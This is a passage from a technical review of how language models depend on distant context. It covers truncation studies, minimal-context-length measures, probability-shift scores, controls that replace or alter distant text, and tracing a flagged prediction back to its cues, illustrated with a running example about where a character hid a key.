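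The score and the human annotation can also disagree when a person needs the context to choose a word but the model predicts it correctly without it. One of the translation models chose the right pronoun in 83 per cent of the examples in one dataset, but it relied on the earlier sentences in only 58 per cent. In the other 25 per cent, it was right without them because its defaults, such as choosing the masculine, happened to be correct. In these cases a low score accurately measures the model, even though the human annotation marks the word as context-sensitive.

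Human translations can also show which words need context, without anyone having to annotate individual words. *Which Tokens Need Context?* (2026) measures how many translated words correspond to each source word, and how that number changes when the surrounding text is included. The number changes most for function words such as articles and pronouns, and stays stable for content words. This method is better for checking which kinds of words a score flags than for labeling each token.

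The closest thing to a ready-made human test for English prose is LAMBADA, described in *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016). The researchers accepted a passage only if two people in a row guessed its last word from the whole passage and none of up to ten people, with three guesses each, guessed it from the last sentence alone. About one candidate passage in 25 passed. The researchers had first removed passages that were too easy for any of four language models, so the selection was not entirely human.

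The LAMBADA experiment by Vakilian and colleagues did not test LSDS, but its results are an indirect check on comparing full and truncated inputs. In 77 per cent of passages, the probability of the right word was more than 0.04 higher with the whole passage than with only the last 32 tokens. The other 23 per cent are not necessarily failures to detect dependence, because the last 32 tokens may already have contained the answer. The passages average only 75 tokens over five or six sentences, so 32 tokens will often include the sentence before the last one, and more than 80 per cent of the passages mention the answer somewhere earlier.

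A direct test of LSDS would start the short window at the beginning of the last sentence, to match what the human readers had. To measure false flags, it would also need passages whose last word people could guess from that sentence alone, which Paperno and colleagues found but discarded. The results would still apply mainly to nouns and names, which make up 85 per cent of the answers in LAMBADA, and to dependencies a few sentences long.

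## How much of ordinary text depends on distant context

Published estimates of the share of tokens that depend on distant context range from 1.4 to 64 per cent on GovReport alone. Most of this spread comes from differences in how far back researchers set the boundary for distant context and how much a prediction had to change for them to count the token as dependent.

### Earlier truncation studies

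Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, trained an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on news articles (Penn Treebank) and on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2). They compared its loss when it had only the last *n* tokens, with *n* from 5 to 1,000, to its loss when it had all the preceding text. Perplexity came within 1 per cent of its full-context value at about 150 tokens on the news articles and 250 on Wikipedia. Changing the model's size altered its perplexity but hardly affected these lengths.

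The averages combined words that differed greatly in how much context helped predict them. Context beyond the last 50 tokens did not improve predictions of words that appeared at least 800 times in the training text, while context more than 200 tokens back still helped predict rarer words. Predictions of determiners such as "the" depended only on the last ten tokens, but text much further back affected predictions of nouns and verbs.

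The researchers also altered the distant text instead of deleting it. Shuffling everything beyond the last 50 tokens had almost no effect on the loss, but replacing that distant text with unrelated text raised the loss. The model apparently retained roughly which distant words had occurred, but not their order. Such a model might retain that Mara's story mentions a key, a barn and a house, but not which building the key is in. Khandelwal and colleagues treat all their measured increases in loss as upper bounds, because the model was not trained on altered text and some of the increase may come from that unfamiliarity.

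Sun and colleagues ran similar tests on transformers in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* Their main model, the Routing Transformer, has 490 million parameters and accepts about 8,000 tokens. Most of its layers attend only to nearby text, but the top two can also attend to distant tokens with related content. The researchers scored 220,000 tokens from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919, using only tokens near the end of each input so that each had about the same amount of context.

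Overall perplexity stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens, but some groups of tokens continued to benefit:

| Tokens | Effect of text more than 2,000 tokens back |
|---|---|
| All tokens | No visible improvement |
| Rare tokens (9% of the sample) | Perplexity falls from about 1,200 to 1,180 at 5,000 tokens, then rises again |
| Later pieces of words that the tokenizer splits | Improvement up to 5,000 tokens |
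| Tokens that last appeared more than 2,000 tokens back (10% of the sample) | Improvement up to 8,000 tokens |

The last group includes names and rare words that the model can copy. The model also learned a few patterns slightly more complex than copying. In the novel *Keith of the Border*, the heading "Chapter IV" comes 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". Changing the earlier heading to "Chapter V" raised the loss on the later "V" by more than 10, which means its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000.

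Perplexity on fiction and on continuous narratives kept improving as context grew to about 5,000 tokens. Discontinuous works, such as magazines and textbooks, gained less from distant text. They made up 31 of the 49 books, so they pulled the average towards no effect.

One test suggests that the limit at 2,000 tokens is partly due to the model. The researchers pasted an exact copy of the tokens to be predicted into the earlier text. The copy made those tokens very easy to predict when it was within the last 512 tokens, but it didn't help when it was more than 2,000 tokens back, where a good reader would still have used it. The flat perplexity curve is therefore weak evidence that the books themselves rarely require distant text.

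### Searching for the shortest sufficient window

Vakilian and colleagues try to separate the needs of the text from the failures of the model by studying only predictions that the model gets right. The search that produces the minimal context length (MCL) works as follows:

1. Choose a position where the model predicts the actual next token correctly and confidently from the full context.
2. Run the model with everything but the last 32 tokens masked.
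3. If the actual next token is now the most probable and leads by at least 0.2, record 32 and stop.
4. Otherwise, extend the window by 16 tokens (64 for long documents) and repeat.

In Mara's story, the model's top prediction is "car" when the window is 32 tokens long, so the search keeps lengthening the window until it includes the passage where the key is hidden and the top prediction becomes "barn".

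The researchers used LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B. Their short documents were news articles, Wikipedia articles and Reddit stories, cut to 1,000 tokens. Their long documents were government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, with contexts of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. They sampled 10,000 positions from 100 documents in each of the six collections.

Their main result is that, in texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80 per cent of the sampled predictions need at most the last 96 tokens, or about 70 English words. The body of the paper gives a higher range, about 80 to 90 per cent for windows of 32 to 96 tokens. The lower range is closer to the exact figures for LLaMA-3, such as 75.2 per cent on GovReport.

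The other predictions form a long tail. In the long documents, the number of predictions with an MCL of *l* falls roughly as a power of *l*, between *l*<sup>−1.5</sup> and *l*<sup>−2</sup>. If a quarter of predictions need more than 96 tokens of context and this curve holds up to 7,000, then between 2 and 6 per cent need more than 1,000. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, even 2 per cent of the qualifying predictions could be many hundreds.

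The numbers for short documents are slightly inflated. The researchers drew equal numbers of contexts from ten length bands. Contexts in the first band have only 32 to 100 tokens, so almost every prediction there counts as settled within 96 tokens. The numbers for long documents don't have this problem.

Vakilian and colleagues repeated the search under many other conditions:

| What they varied | Models | Result |
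|---|---|---|
| Model size: 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters | Llama | Similar distribution |
| Required lead: 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 | LLaMA-3-8B | Similar distribution |
| Eight languages | Qwen2-7B | Exponents from −2.30 (Thai) to −2.63 (English) |
| Medical and mathematical texts of up to 1,024 tokens | All three main models | Similar distribution |
| Python code, with contexts of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens | All three main models | Similar distribution |
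| Step-by-step reasoning written by a model | Qwen2.5-7B | Slightly more local |
| Whole words, first pieces and later pieces | Mistral on news, Qwen2 on stories | No meaningful difference |
| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Mistral on news, Qwen2 on stories | Adjectives and adverbs need long windows slightly more often |

The exponents describe how quickly predictions become rarer as the context they need gets longer. Each time the context length doubles, the number of predictions that need it falls by a factor of about six in English and five in Thai, although the tokenizer may account for some of the difference between the languages. The results are similar for whole words and word pieces, so the ease of finishing a word is probably not the only reason most predictions look local.

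### The tokens that the search leaves out

All of these checks use the same filter, so none of them can reveal a bias that the filter introduces. The filter excludes any token that the model fails to predict correctly and confidently from the full context. This protects the result from the model's mistakes, but it also removes many of the tokens most likely to need distant text. Rare words are hard to predict, and in both of the earlier studies they benefit most from long contexts. For example, the first token of "Melquíades" depends on the earlier mentions but remains too improbable to have an MCL.

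The 75 to 80 per cent figure applies only to tokens that the model already predicts well, so it cannot be read as a share of all tokens. Suppose that the filter keeps 500 tokens out of 1,000 and that 80 per cent of these, or 400, need at most 96 tokens of context. The share for the whole text would be 40 per cent if none of the excluded tokens could be predicted from that little context, and 90 per cent if all of them could. Many excluded tokens probably depend on no particular passage, near or far. When "friend" and "neighbour" both fit, for instance, more text may never make the author's choice predictable.

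The search can also stop too early. A model that habitually guesses "barn" after "fetch it from the" would get an MCL of 32 in Mara's story, although a careful reader would need the opening to know the answer. Because the search stops at the first window that works, it does not test whether a slightly longer window would make the prediction wrong again.

### Matching the whole prediction

The distribution-aware minimal context length (DaMCL) drops the requirement that the model be right. It is the shortest window whose next-token distribution is close enough to the full-context one:

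$$\text{DaMCL}(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,l : d(P_l, P) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Here $P_l$ is the distribution given the last *l* tokens, *P* is the full-context distribution and *d* is usually the Jensen-Shannon distance. Vakilian and colleagues try values of 0.1 and 0.2 for *ε*. The definition does not use the actual next token, so it also applies when the model's prediction is wrong or when the text has several sensible continuations.

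With LLaMA-3, many fewer cases pass this test than pass the MCL test:

| Collection | Window | Settled by MCL | Settled by DaMCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 tokens | 75.2% | 36.4% |
| News articles | 64 tokens | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| Wikipedia | 64 tokens | 78.2% | 31.7% |

The paper does not state which value of *ε* produced the last column, but the two criteria give very different results. By one criterion, a quarter of the predictions in government reports need more than 96 tokens of context, compared with nearly two thirds by the other.

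The two criteria can disagree about the same prediction. Suppose the model gives "barn" a probability of 0.7 and "car" 0.1 with Mara's full story, but gives "barn" 0.5, "car" 0.3 and "house" 0.2 with a medium-length window. "Barn" leads by 0.2 in the window, so the MCL search stops. The unfiltered Jensen-Shannon distance between the two predictions is 0.19 with natural logarithms, so the window passes at *ε* = 0.2 and fails at 0.1. Nucleus filtering at 0.9 removes "car" from the full-context distribution only, which raises the distance to 0.35, and the window then fails at both values.

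The effect of truncation therefore depends on how a program uses the prediction. A program that always picks the most probable word would write "barn" with either input. One that samples from the unfiltered distribution would write "car" three times as often with the shorter input.

The filtering method matters for the same reason. When Vakilian and colleagues kept only the most probable token, short windows remained common even at *ε* = 0.1. With one token in each distribution, the distance is zero if the tokens match and at its maximum if they don't, so the test detects only changes in the model's first choice. Keeping the top five or ten tokens, or using nucleus filtering, gave a much flatter spread of lengths, because it takes more text to reproduce the probabilities of the alternatives than to reproduce the first choice.

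DaMCL is also much more sensitive than the LSDS cut-off of 0.6 for flagging tokens. At *ε* = 0.1, a rise in one token's probability from zero to 0.1 is enough for a prediction to fail, so many of the predictions that DaMCL counts as unsettled may have changed only a little.

### Which tokens gain from more text

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* starts where the MCL experiments stop. It uses six long books from PG-19 and three models with extended context limits: Yi-6B, YaRN-7B and LongLoRA-7B. The researchers doubled the context repeatedly, from 2,000 tokens up to 64,000, and recorded whether each token became more or less probable. The ranges below cover the three models:

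| Context extended | Tokens that became more probable | Tokens that became less probable |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 tokens | 52.6–55.0% | 43.7–45.3% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 tokens | 49.2–54.7% | 41.8–45.2% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 tokens | 39.8–45.3% | 35.4–41.8% |

The paper concludes that a large share of tokens benefit from distant text, whereas human writers only occasionally refer back that far, as in foreshadowing. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a rise in probability from 0.500 to 0.501 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.7. If extra text disturbed predictions at random, about half of the changed probabilities would rise. In fact, about 55 per cent rose at the first doubling and 52 to 53 per cent at the last.

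The average benefit is correspondingly small. Extending the context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens lowers the paper's "perplexity" by 0.008 or 0.009. The paper's formula omits the exponential, so these figures are reductions in average loss, equivalent to a fall in true perplexity of slightly under 1 per cent.

Nouns and adjectives gain most from distant context on average, while function words and punctuation usually gain least. The first piece of a split word gains more than the later pieces in every word class except function words. This matches "Melquíades", where predicting "Mel" depends on the earlier mentions and "ades" is easy to predict without them.

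Repetition explains part of the benefit. For each token, the researchers counted how often the five-token sequence ending in it appeared in the original context and in the added text. Tokens whose sequence was relatively more common in the added text tended to benefit more, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.53. These correlations are consistent with the copying that Sun and colleagues observed but leave much of the variation unexplained.

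The results for word frequency are harder to interpret. The paper states that the probabilities of rare tokens change more when the context grows, which would agree with the earlier studies. But it reports positive correlations between a token's frequency in training text and the size of the change. Taken at face value, these mean that the probabilities of frequent tokens change more.

Both *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* and Vakilian and colleagues find that adjectives depend relatively heavily on distant text, but they disagree about nouns. Nouns are among the tokens that benefit most from distant text in the first study, but they need long windows less often than adjectives and adverbs in the second. The two studies also disagree about whether the first pieces of words differ from other tokens in how much they depend on distant text.

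The designs differ enough to explain this. The first study averages over all tokens and measures the benefit of text more than 2,000 tokens back. The second includes only confident, correct predictions, and its word-class tests use documents cut to 1,000 tokens. A name last seen 5,000 tokens earlier could add a large gain in the first study, but the second study's word-class tests could not include it. The nouns that pass the MCL filter may often be ones that a recent sentence or a fixed phrase has made obvious. To settle the matter, someone would have to apply both measures to the same tokens.

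### Growing confidence

Longer contexts also make models more confident. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, the probability of the model's first choice rises with context length, whether that choice is right or wrong. Part of the improvement in average loss may therefore come from this added confidence rather than from specific information in the distant text.

Every comparison of full and truncated inputs also changes the input's length, which may itself affect the model's predictions. If the probability of "barn" rises from 0.6 to 0.7 when the full story is available, the model may have used the sentence about the key, or it may simply predict more confidently when its input is long. One control is to replace the distant text with an equally long passage from another book. If the probability still rises, that rise cannot depend on what the original text said.

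A model can become more confident without becoming overconfident. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, compared models' average loss with the average entropy of their predictions, which is the loss they would have if their probabilities were exactly right. At long contexts, the two agreed closely for OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained themselves. For Qwen3 8B, the entropy was consistently lower than the loss, so that model was overconfident.

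### A slow decline in average loss

The same study also found evidence against the claim that a short window usually suffices. On web pages, the models' average loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or just over 2,000 tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Loss also kept falling on Wikipedia articles, but it seemed to level off on poetry. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether the difference is due to the poems themselves or to how much poetry the models were trained on.

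This is compatible with most predictions being local. As the context grew, a larger share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, while uncertainty about the others fell slowly. The two changes contributed about equally to the decline in average entropy. Distant text therefore seems to be decisive for some predictions and to slightly affect many more. MCL is suited to finding the decisive cases, while a strict DaMCL threshold also detects many of the slight ones.

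However, the researchers scored each token only once, with all the text before it, instead of truncating the input. The tokens with the longest contexts were therefore also the furthest into their documents. If web pages tend to end with lists or standard notices that are easy to predict from nearby words, loss would fall towards the end even if the model didn't use distant text. Scoring the same tokens with several context lengths would remove this problem.

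In a separate measurement that did not use a language model, the researchers calculated the mutual information between pairs of characters, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the web pages, it was small but still detectable at distances of thousands of characters. This confirms that the texts contain long-range regularities, but a model might not need distant text to use them. For example, if a page is about farming throughout, its first and last paragraphs will share vocabulary, but a model may be able to infer the topic from the sentences just before the last paragraph.

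### Comparing the shares on one collection

GovReport appears in enough studies to show how much the criterion matters:

| Study | Short window | What counts as dependence | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakilian and colleagues, DaMCL | 96 tokens | Distribution not yet close to the full-context one | 63.6% |
| Vakilian and colleagues, MCL | 96 tokens | Correct token not yet ahead by 0.2 | 24.8% of confident, correct predictions |
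| Fang and colleagues | Not stated | LSD above 2 | Under 10% |
| Vakilian and colleagues, likelihood label | 32 tokens | LSD above 2 and LCL of at least −1 | About 5% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 4,096 tokens | LSD above 2 and LCL above −2 | 1.4% |

The figure from Fang and colleagues is hard to interpret because the window could be 64 or 4,096 tokens. They also report that most tokens in the collection have an LSD below 0.5, so their probability with the distant text is less than 1.65 times their probability without it.

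The lowest share comes from the largest sample, 327.5 million tokens. Qiao and colleagues used a window long enough to contain several pages, so they did not count tokens that depend on the previous page. They also excluded tokens that the full input made only slightly more probable and tokens that remained improbable even with it. The median document had 330 qualifying tokens out of about 32,768, or about 1%, which is still several per page.

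In the same study, the model predicted another 25.2 per cent of tokens reasonably well from the full context but even better from the last 4,096 tokens alone. Even a slight loss of probability counted here, whereas the 1.4 per cent had to show a large gain. Many of the 25.2 per cent may have barely changed, so comparing the two percentages does not show how much more often distant text harms predictions than helps them.

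Other researchers can therefore use the estimated percentage only if it is reported with the window length and the required change. It would be even more informative to report the percentage at several cut-offs, such as LSDs of 0.5, 1 and 2, both for all tokens and for the well-predicted ones.

### How far the results extend to other models

Most of these estimates come from small models. The MCL and DaMCL experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters, as did Scheibner and colleagues. Qiao and colleagues selected their tokens with Llama-3.1-8B. The most recent of these models is Qwen3 8B, from 2025. Leading models in late 2026 are far more capable. Their shares could be higher if they are better at finding a relevant sentence 50,000 tokens back, or lower if they are better at guessing from the last paragraph.

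The evidence on scale is mixed. The distribution of MCL hardly changed between Llama models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. But when Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its predictions from short contexts quickly approached their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. If that pattern holds for larger models, longer training may increase the share of tokens whose predictions depend on distant text.

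## What a high or low score shows about the model

A score shows only how much this model's prediction changed when this text was removed in this way. In Mara's case, the score does not by itself show that the model used the sentence about where she hid the key, because other features of the distant text could have caused the same change.

### The difference as a treatment effect

Fang and colleagues describe a token's LSD as an estimate of an individual treatment effect, which is the difference a treatment makes to one person. In this analogy, the distant text is the treatment and the token is the patient. A doctor can never observe this difference directly, because the same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, but a researcher can run a language model on both the full and truncated inputs and subtract the results. The LSD is therefore an almost exact measure of how truncation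 changes one prediction.

It is not entirely clear what causes the difference in predictions between full and truncated inputs. Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement with full inputs solely to the long context, but truncation removes the content of the distant text, shortens the input and, without precautions, changes the position numbers. Replacing the distant text with a passage of the same length that contains nothing useful would separate the effect of the content from the other two, much as a placebo does in a drug trial.

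Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, ran this kind of test. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu measured how far the log-probability of the right number fell when other material filled the input to a fixed length. These are the median falls for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens:

| Material around the statement | Fall in log-probability (nats) |
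|---|---|
| Random numbers, visible to the model | 0.004 |
| The same numbers, masked | 1.20 |
| Other statements about secret codes | 4.76 |

Length alone made almost no difference in this task, so a large LSD in a similar task would mostly reflect content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* used the masked condition to argue that length itself is harmful, reporting that performance dropped by at least 7.9 per cent with 30,000 masked tokens between the evidence and the question. Liu reproduced the drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but attributes the harm in the retrieval task to the long gap in position numbers, which did not occur in the models' training. A mask that hides everything before the short window leaves no such gap, unless the first tokens of the text stay visible.

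Liu's retrieval results come from one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters. Added length also sometimes lowered accuracy. On MMLU, 4,096 tokens of blank space reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1 to 36.0 per cent, while neutral text reduced it only to 57.5 per cent. Researchers therefore need to measure how length affects their own model on their kind of text.

### A low score when the fact appears twice

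Suppose the last 32 tokens of Mara's story include the words "the key was still in the barn", and the model gives "barn" a probability of 0.7 with both the full and the truncated input. The score is zero, but with the full input the model may still have used the distant scene, the recent sentence or both.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why removal tests have this weakness. These tests identify a cause by checking whether the effect disappears without it. If two causes are each sufficient, removing either one alone leaves the effect in place, so the test misses both. Mueller writes about components inside neural networks, but the same reasoning applies to passages in a text.

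Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens with questions about long documents. They selected questions whose answer depended on a fact stated in more than one place, and kept those that each model answered correctly. They then hid either the passage that the benchmark lists as the source or every passage they had found that states the fact:

| Model | Still correct with the listed passage hidden | Still correct with every copy hidden |
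|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41 to 56 per cent of the answers, hiding the listed passage made no difference but hiding every copy did. These answers depended on the fact, although hiding only the listed passage suggested they didn't. The percentages are rough because each model had only 25 to 32 such questions. They also don't show which copy a model used when several were available.

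Truncation avoids part of this problem because it removes all the distant copies at once, so only a copy inside the short window can hide the dependence. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun and colleagues deleted distant copies of the tokens to be predicted. This made those tokens harder to predict when the last copy was more than 2,000 tokens back, but had no effect when there was a nearer one. They concluded that the model relies only on the most recent copy. The result is equally consistent with a model that uses both copies and can predict the token from either one alone.

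### A high score without a particular fact

Distant text can also change a prediction by establishing a topic or style. Suppose the earlier chapters never mention the key but take place on a farm. Including them might raise the probability of "barn" from 0.1 to 0.4 and that of "house" from 0.2 to 0.3, while lowering that of "car" from 0.7 to 0.3. The prediction depends on the distant text, even though that text doesn't state where Mara is going.

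Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, give an example with much shorter texts. They placed various sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in the logit of "Berlin", the raw score that the model converts into a probability:

| Text placed first | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
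| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The sentence about France contains no information about Germany, but it shows what kind of answer should follow. The sentence about computers is irrelevant but still lowers the logit. A researcher who saw only that the prediction changed could not tell these cases from one where the model used a relevant fact.

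### More confidence, or a worse prediction

A longer input can make a model more confident without changing how it ranks the candidate words. Suppose a model assigns "barn" a probability of 0.5, "house" 0.3 and "car" 0.2 when it sees the short window, and 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08 when it sees the full story. "Barn" leads in both cases, and "house" is still one and a half times as probable as "car". This change may only reflect the growing confidence with longer inputs that *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* found.

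The full text can also make the model's prediction worse. Suppose the earlier chapters of a story repeatedly place a key in the barn, but the last 32 tokens mention that Mara moved it to the house that morning. From those 32 tokens alone, the model gives "house" 0.7, "car" 0.2 and "barn" 0.1. With the full story, it gives "barn" 0.6, "house" 0.3 and "car" 0.1. The distance between the predictions is large because the model used outdated information.

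Conflicting statements can strongly affect a prediction, as Liu's experiment shows with inputs that gave the river a second code. Across five models and inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the average fall in the right number's log-probability was 0.02 to 0.34 nats without a conflicting statement and 1.38 to 3.24 nats with at least one. Part of this fall comes from the contradiction, since the text gave no reason to prefer either code. A model that divided its probability evenly between two codes would lose 0.69 nats, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 nats with one conflicting statement at 2,048 tokens.

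### What distant text contributes on average

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, tested which features of distant text help a model. They measured usable information, which is the reduction in loss that a given kind of model can achieve with the extra text:

$$I(X \to Y) = \text{loss}(Y) - \text{loss}(Y \mid X)$$

Here *Y* is the next token, *X* is the text before it, and each loss is the lowest average that any model of the chosen kind can reach. The restriction to one kind of model matters because a text can contain information that those models can't use. For example, a password's hash is a scrambled code computed from the password. In principle the hash almost identifies the password, but no practical program can recover the password from it, so it contains no usable information about the password.

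The experiment used the GPT-2 architecture and English Wikipedia articles:

1. Train one model with only nearby text and another with 512 additional tokens of earlier text.
2. For each alteration, such as shuffling the words, train a new model on text in which only the earlier 512 tokens are altered.
3. Measure each model's loss on new articles, separately for the first 256 tokens after the earlier text (mid-range) and the next 256 (long-range).
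4. Calculate how much of the benefit of the earlier text the alteration removes:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{altered}} - \text{loss}_{\text{full}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{nearby}} - \text{loss}_{\text{full}}}$$

A share of 0 means the altered text is as useful as the original, and a share of 1 means it is no more useful than having no earlier text.

| Change to the earlier 512 tokens | Removed, mid-range | Removed, long-range |
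|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle the order of three-word groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words inside each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only the nouns | 20% | None (predictions improved) |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the 512 tokens before them in the same article | 55% | 69% |

In the paper's detailed results, shuffling words within sentences removed 55 per cent of the usable information at long range, and deleting everything except nouns removed 20 per cent at mid-range. These results don't support the abstract's claim that both alterations remove less than 15 per cent at both ranges. Some other alterations did stay below 15 per cent; for example, keeping only nouns and verbs removed 13 per cent at mid-range.

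The last row of the table tests whether distant text helps mainly by indicating the topic. Replacing it with earlier text from the same article, which usually has the same topic and style, preserved only 45 per cent of the benefit at mid-range and 31 per cent at long range. Even these figures may overstate the role of topic, because the substitute text can contain some of the same names and facts.

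The percentages are shares of a small improvement, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4 per cent, or roughly 0.04 nats per token. The improvement from keeping only nouns also shows that the measurements are imperfect, because deleting words cannot add information. O'Connor and Andreas suggest that the deletion reduced overfitting, meaning the models memorized less of their training text.

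These averages can hide tokens for which word order is essential. Sun and colleagues found that shuffling text more than 2,000 tokens back hardly affected overall perplexity. But for tokens that the model could copy only from that distant text, shuffling was almost as harmful as replacing the text with a passage from another book (perplexity was 172 with shuffling and 174 with replacement).

O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model for each alteration, so their main results show what a model can learn to extract from altered text. When they altered the text only during testing, deleting words worsened predictions much more. A full-versus-truncated comparison also tests an already trained model, so its scores may partly reflect the effect of an unfamiliar kind of input. O'Connor and Andreas used small models from 2021 with contexts of about a thousand tokens, so current models may make much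 more use of word order and detailed facts.

### When predictions should agree at different lengths

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, seem to take the opposite view of differences between long and short inputs. They treat such differences as an obstacle to length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. Their "long-short misalignment" score compares the predictions *y* and *y′* that a model makes from two different lengths of the same text:

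$$-\sum_t \left[\,y'(t)\log y(t) + y(t)\log y'(t)\,\right]$$

Across seven models, higher misalignment went with higher log-perplexity on 16,000-token texts (a correlation of 0.85) and lower scores on LongBench-E, a set of long-document tasks (−0.85). Du and colleagues do not claim from these correlations that misalignment causes poor performance. The misalignment score also rises with the model's uncertainty, so it can be above zero even when the two predictions are identical. Comparing Mara's full-story prediction with itself, for example, gives 1.60. A model can therefore get a lower score by being more confident, even if its predictions are no more consistent.

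The two views conflict much less than they appear, because Du and colleagues compare inputs of similar length, from half the training length to the full length. Inputs of 6,000 and 8,000 tokens share most of their text, so their predictions should usually agree. A 32-token input lacks nearly all the text in an 8,000-token input, so a large difference in predictions may be appropriate.

Their training experiments support this distinction. Adding a small penalty for misalignment raised one model's LongBench-E score from 23.4 to 25.8. When they allowed the two inputs to differ by up to the full training length instead of half of it, the score fell to 19.1 and perplexity rose from 5.77 to 12.52. Forcing a model to make the same prediction with and without most of the text apparently makes it use the removed text less.

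If Mara hid the key 7,000 tokens back, predictions from the last 6,000 and the last 8,000 tokens should differ, but the penalty would still discourage the difference. In a question-answering test with 16,000-token inputs, the penalty reduced accuracy only from 75 to 73 per cent when the relevant fact was at the beginning, and raised it from 30 to 38 per cent when the fact was in the middle.

### Controls that separate the explanations

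**Report the direction and the leading word.** Vakilian and colleagues' probability shift supplies the sign that a Jensen-Shannon distance lacks, and it needs no further runs. For the examples in this section, with natural logarithms and no filtering, the results are:

| Case | Distance | Most probable word, short window → full story | Change in the probability of the actual next word |
|---|---|---|---|
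| Original story | 0.50 | car → barn | +0.6 |
| Fact repeated nearby | 0 | barn → barn | 0 |
| Farm setting only | 0.31 | car → barn | +0.3 |
| More confidence | 0.23 | barn → barn | +0.3 |
| Outdated fact | 0.39 | house → barn | −0.4 |

A negative score shows that the distant context made the model's prediction worse. If the model's top-ranked word is the same with the full and truncated inputs, the distant context may only have made the model more confident in that word. The scores can look the same whether the model used a specific fact from a story or only its general topic, such as a farm setting, so telling these apart requires new inputs.

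**Replace the distant text with other text of the same length.** Khandelwal and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both used unrelated passages for this. Adding a passage on the same topic, as O'Connor and Andreas did, makes it possible to divide the LSD into parts. Suppose that the results for "barn" are as follows:

| Text before the last 32 tokens | Probability of "barn" | Rise in log-probability from the row above |
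|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | |
| Unrelated text | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| A different story set on a farm | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Mara's story | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The three rises add up to the LSD of 1.95. Length accounts for about a tenth of it, the farm setting for nearly half, and the particular content of Mara's story for the rest. This division is approximate, because unrelated text can affect a prediction too, as the sentence about computers did. Averaging over several replacement passages makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

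A researcher can test whether a model uses a particular fact by changing that fact in the distant text. If the text puts the key in the mill instead of the barn, a model that uses this fact should favour "mill", while a model that relies on the farm setting should still favour "barn". The changed chapter number in *Keith of the Border* was a test of this kind. The researcher has to change every mention of the fact, since a story that names both places would test how the model handles a contradiction.

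When the score is low because the short window repeats the fact, the researcher can delete the repetition from both inputs and run the comparison again. If the probability of "barn" then falls to 0.1 with the short window but stays at 0.7 with the full story, the model can use the distant passage. This result doesn't show whether the model used that passage while the nearby copy was present.

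## Tracing a flagged prediction to its source in the context

A high score for "barn" means something outside the short window changed the prediction, but the text outside the window may be two hundred pages long. Finding the passage responsible is called context attribution. Researchers either remove parts of the text and see which removals change the prediction, or calculate how sensitive the prediction is to each word.

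### From a flagged word to its cues

Sarti and colleagues combine flagging and tracing in a method called PECoRe, which they tested on translation. Suppose a model has to translate "Are they at the hotel?" into French, and an earlier sentence shows that "they" are women.

1. Translate the sentence with the earlier text in the input. The model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", with the feminine pronoun *elles*.
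2. Run the model without the earlier text, but make it score the same translation word by word. Left to itself, it would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", and the two sets of predictions would no longer line up.
3. Score how much the prediction changes at each word, and flag the words that stand out. Here that is *elles*.
4. Find the word the model would have chosen at that point without the earlier text. After "Sont-", it is the masculine *ils*.
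5. Score each earlier word by its effect on the choice between *elles* and *ils*, and keep the highest-scoring ones. These are the cues.

The first three steps find the words that depend on context, and the last two find what they depend on. Comparing *elles* with *ils* matters because many words make a pronoun likely here, but few of them make *elles* more likely than *ils*.

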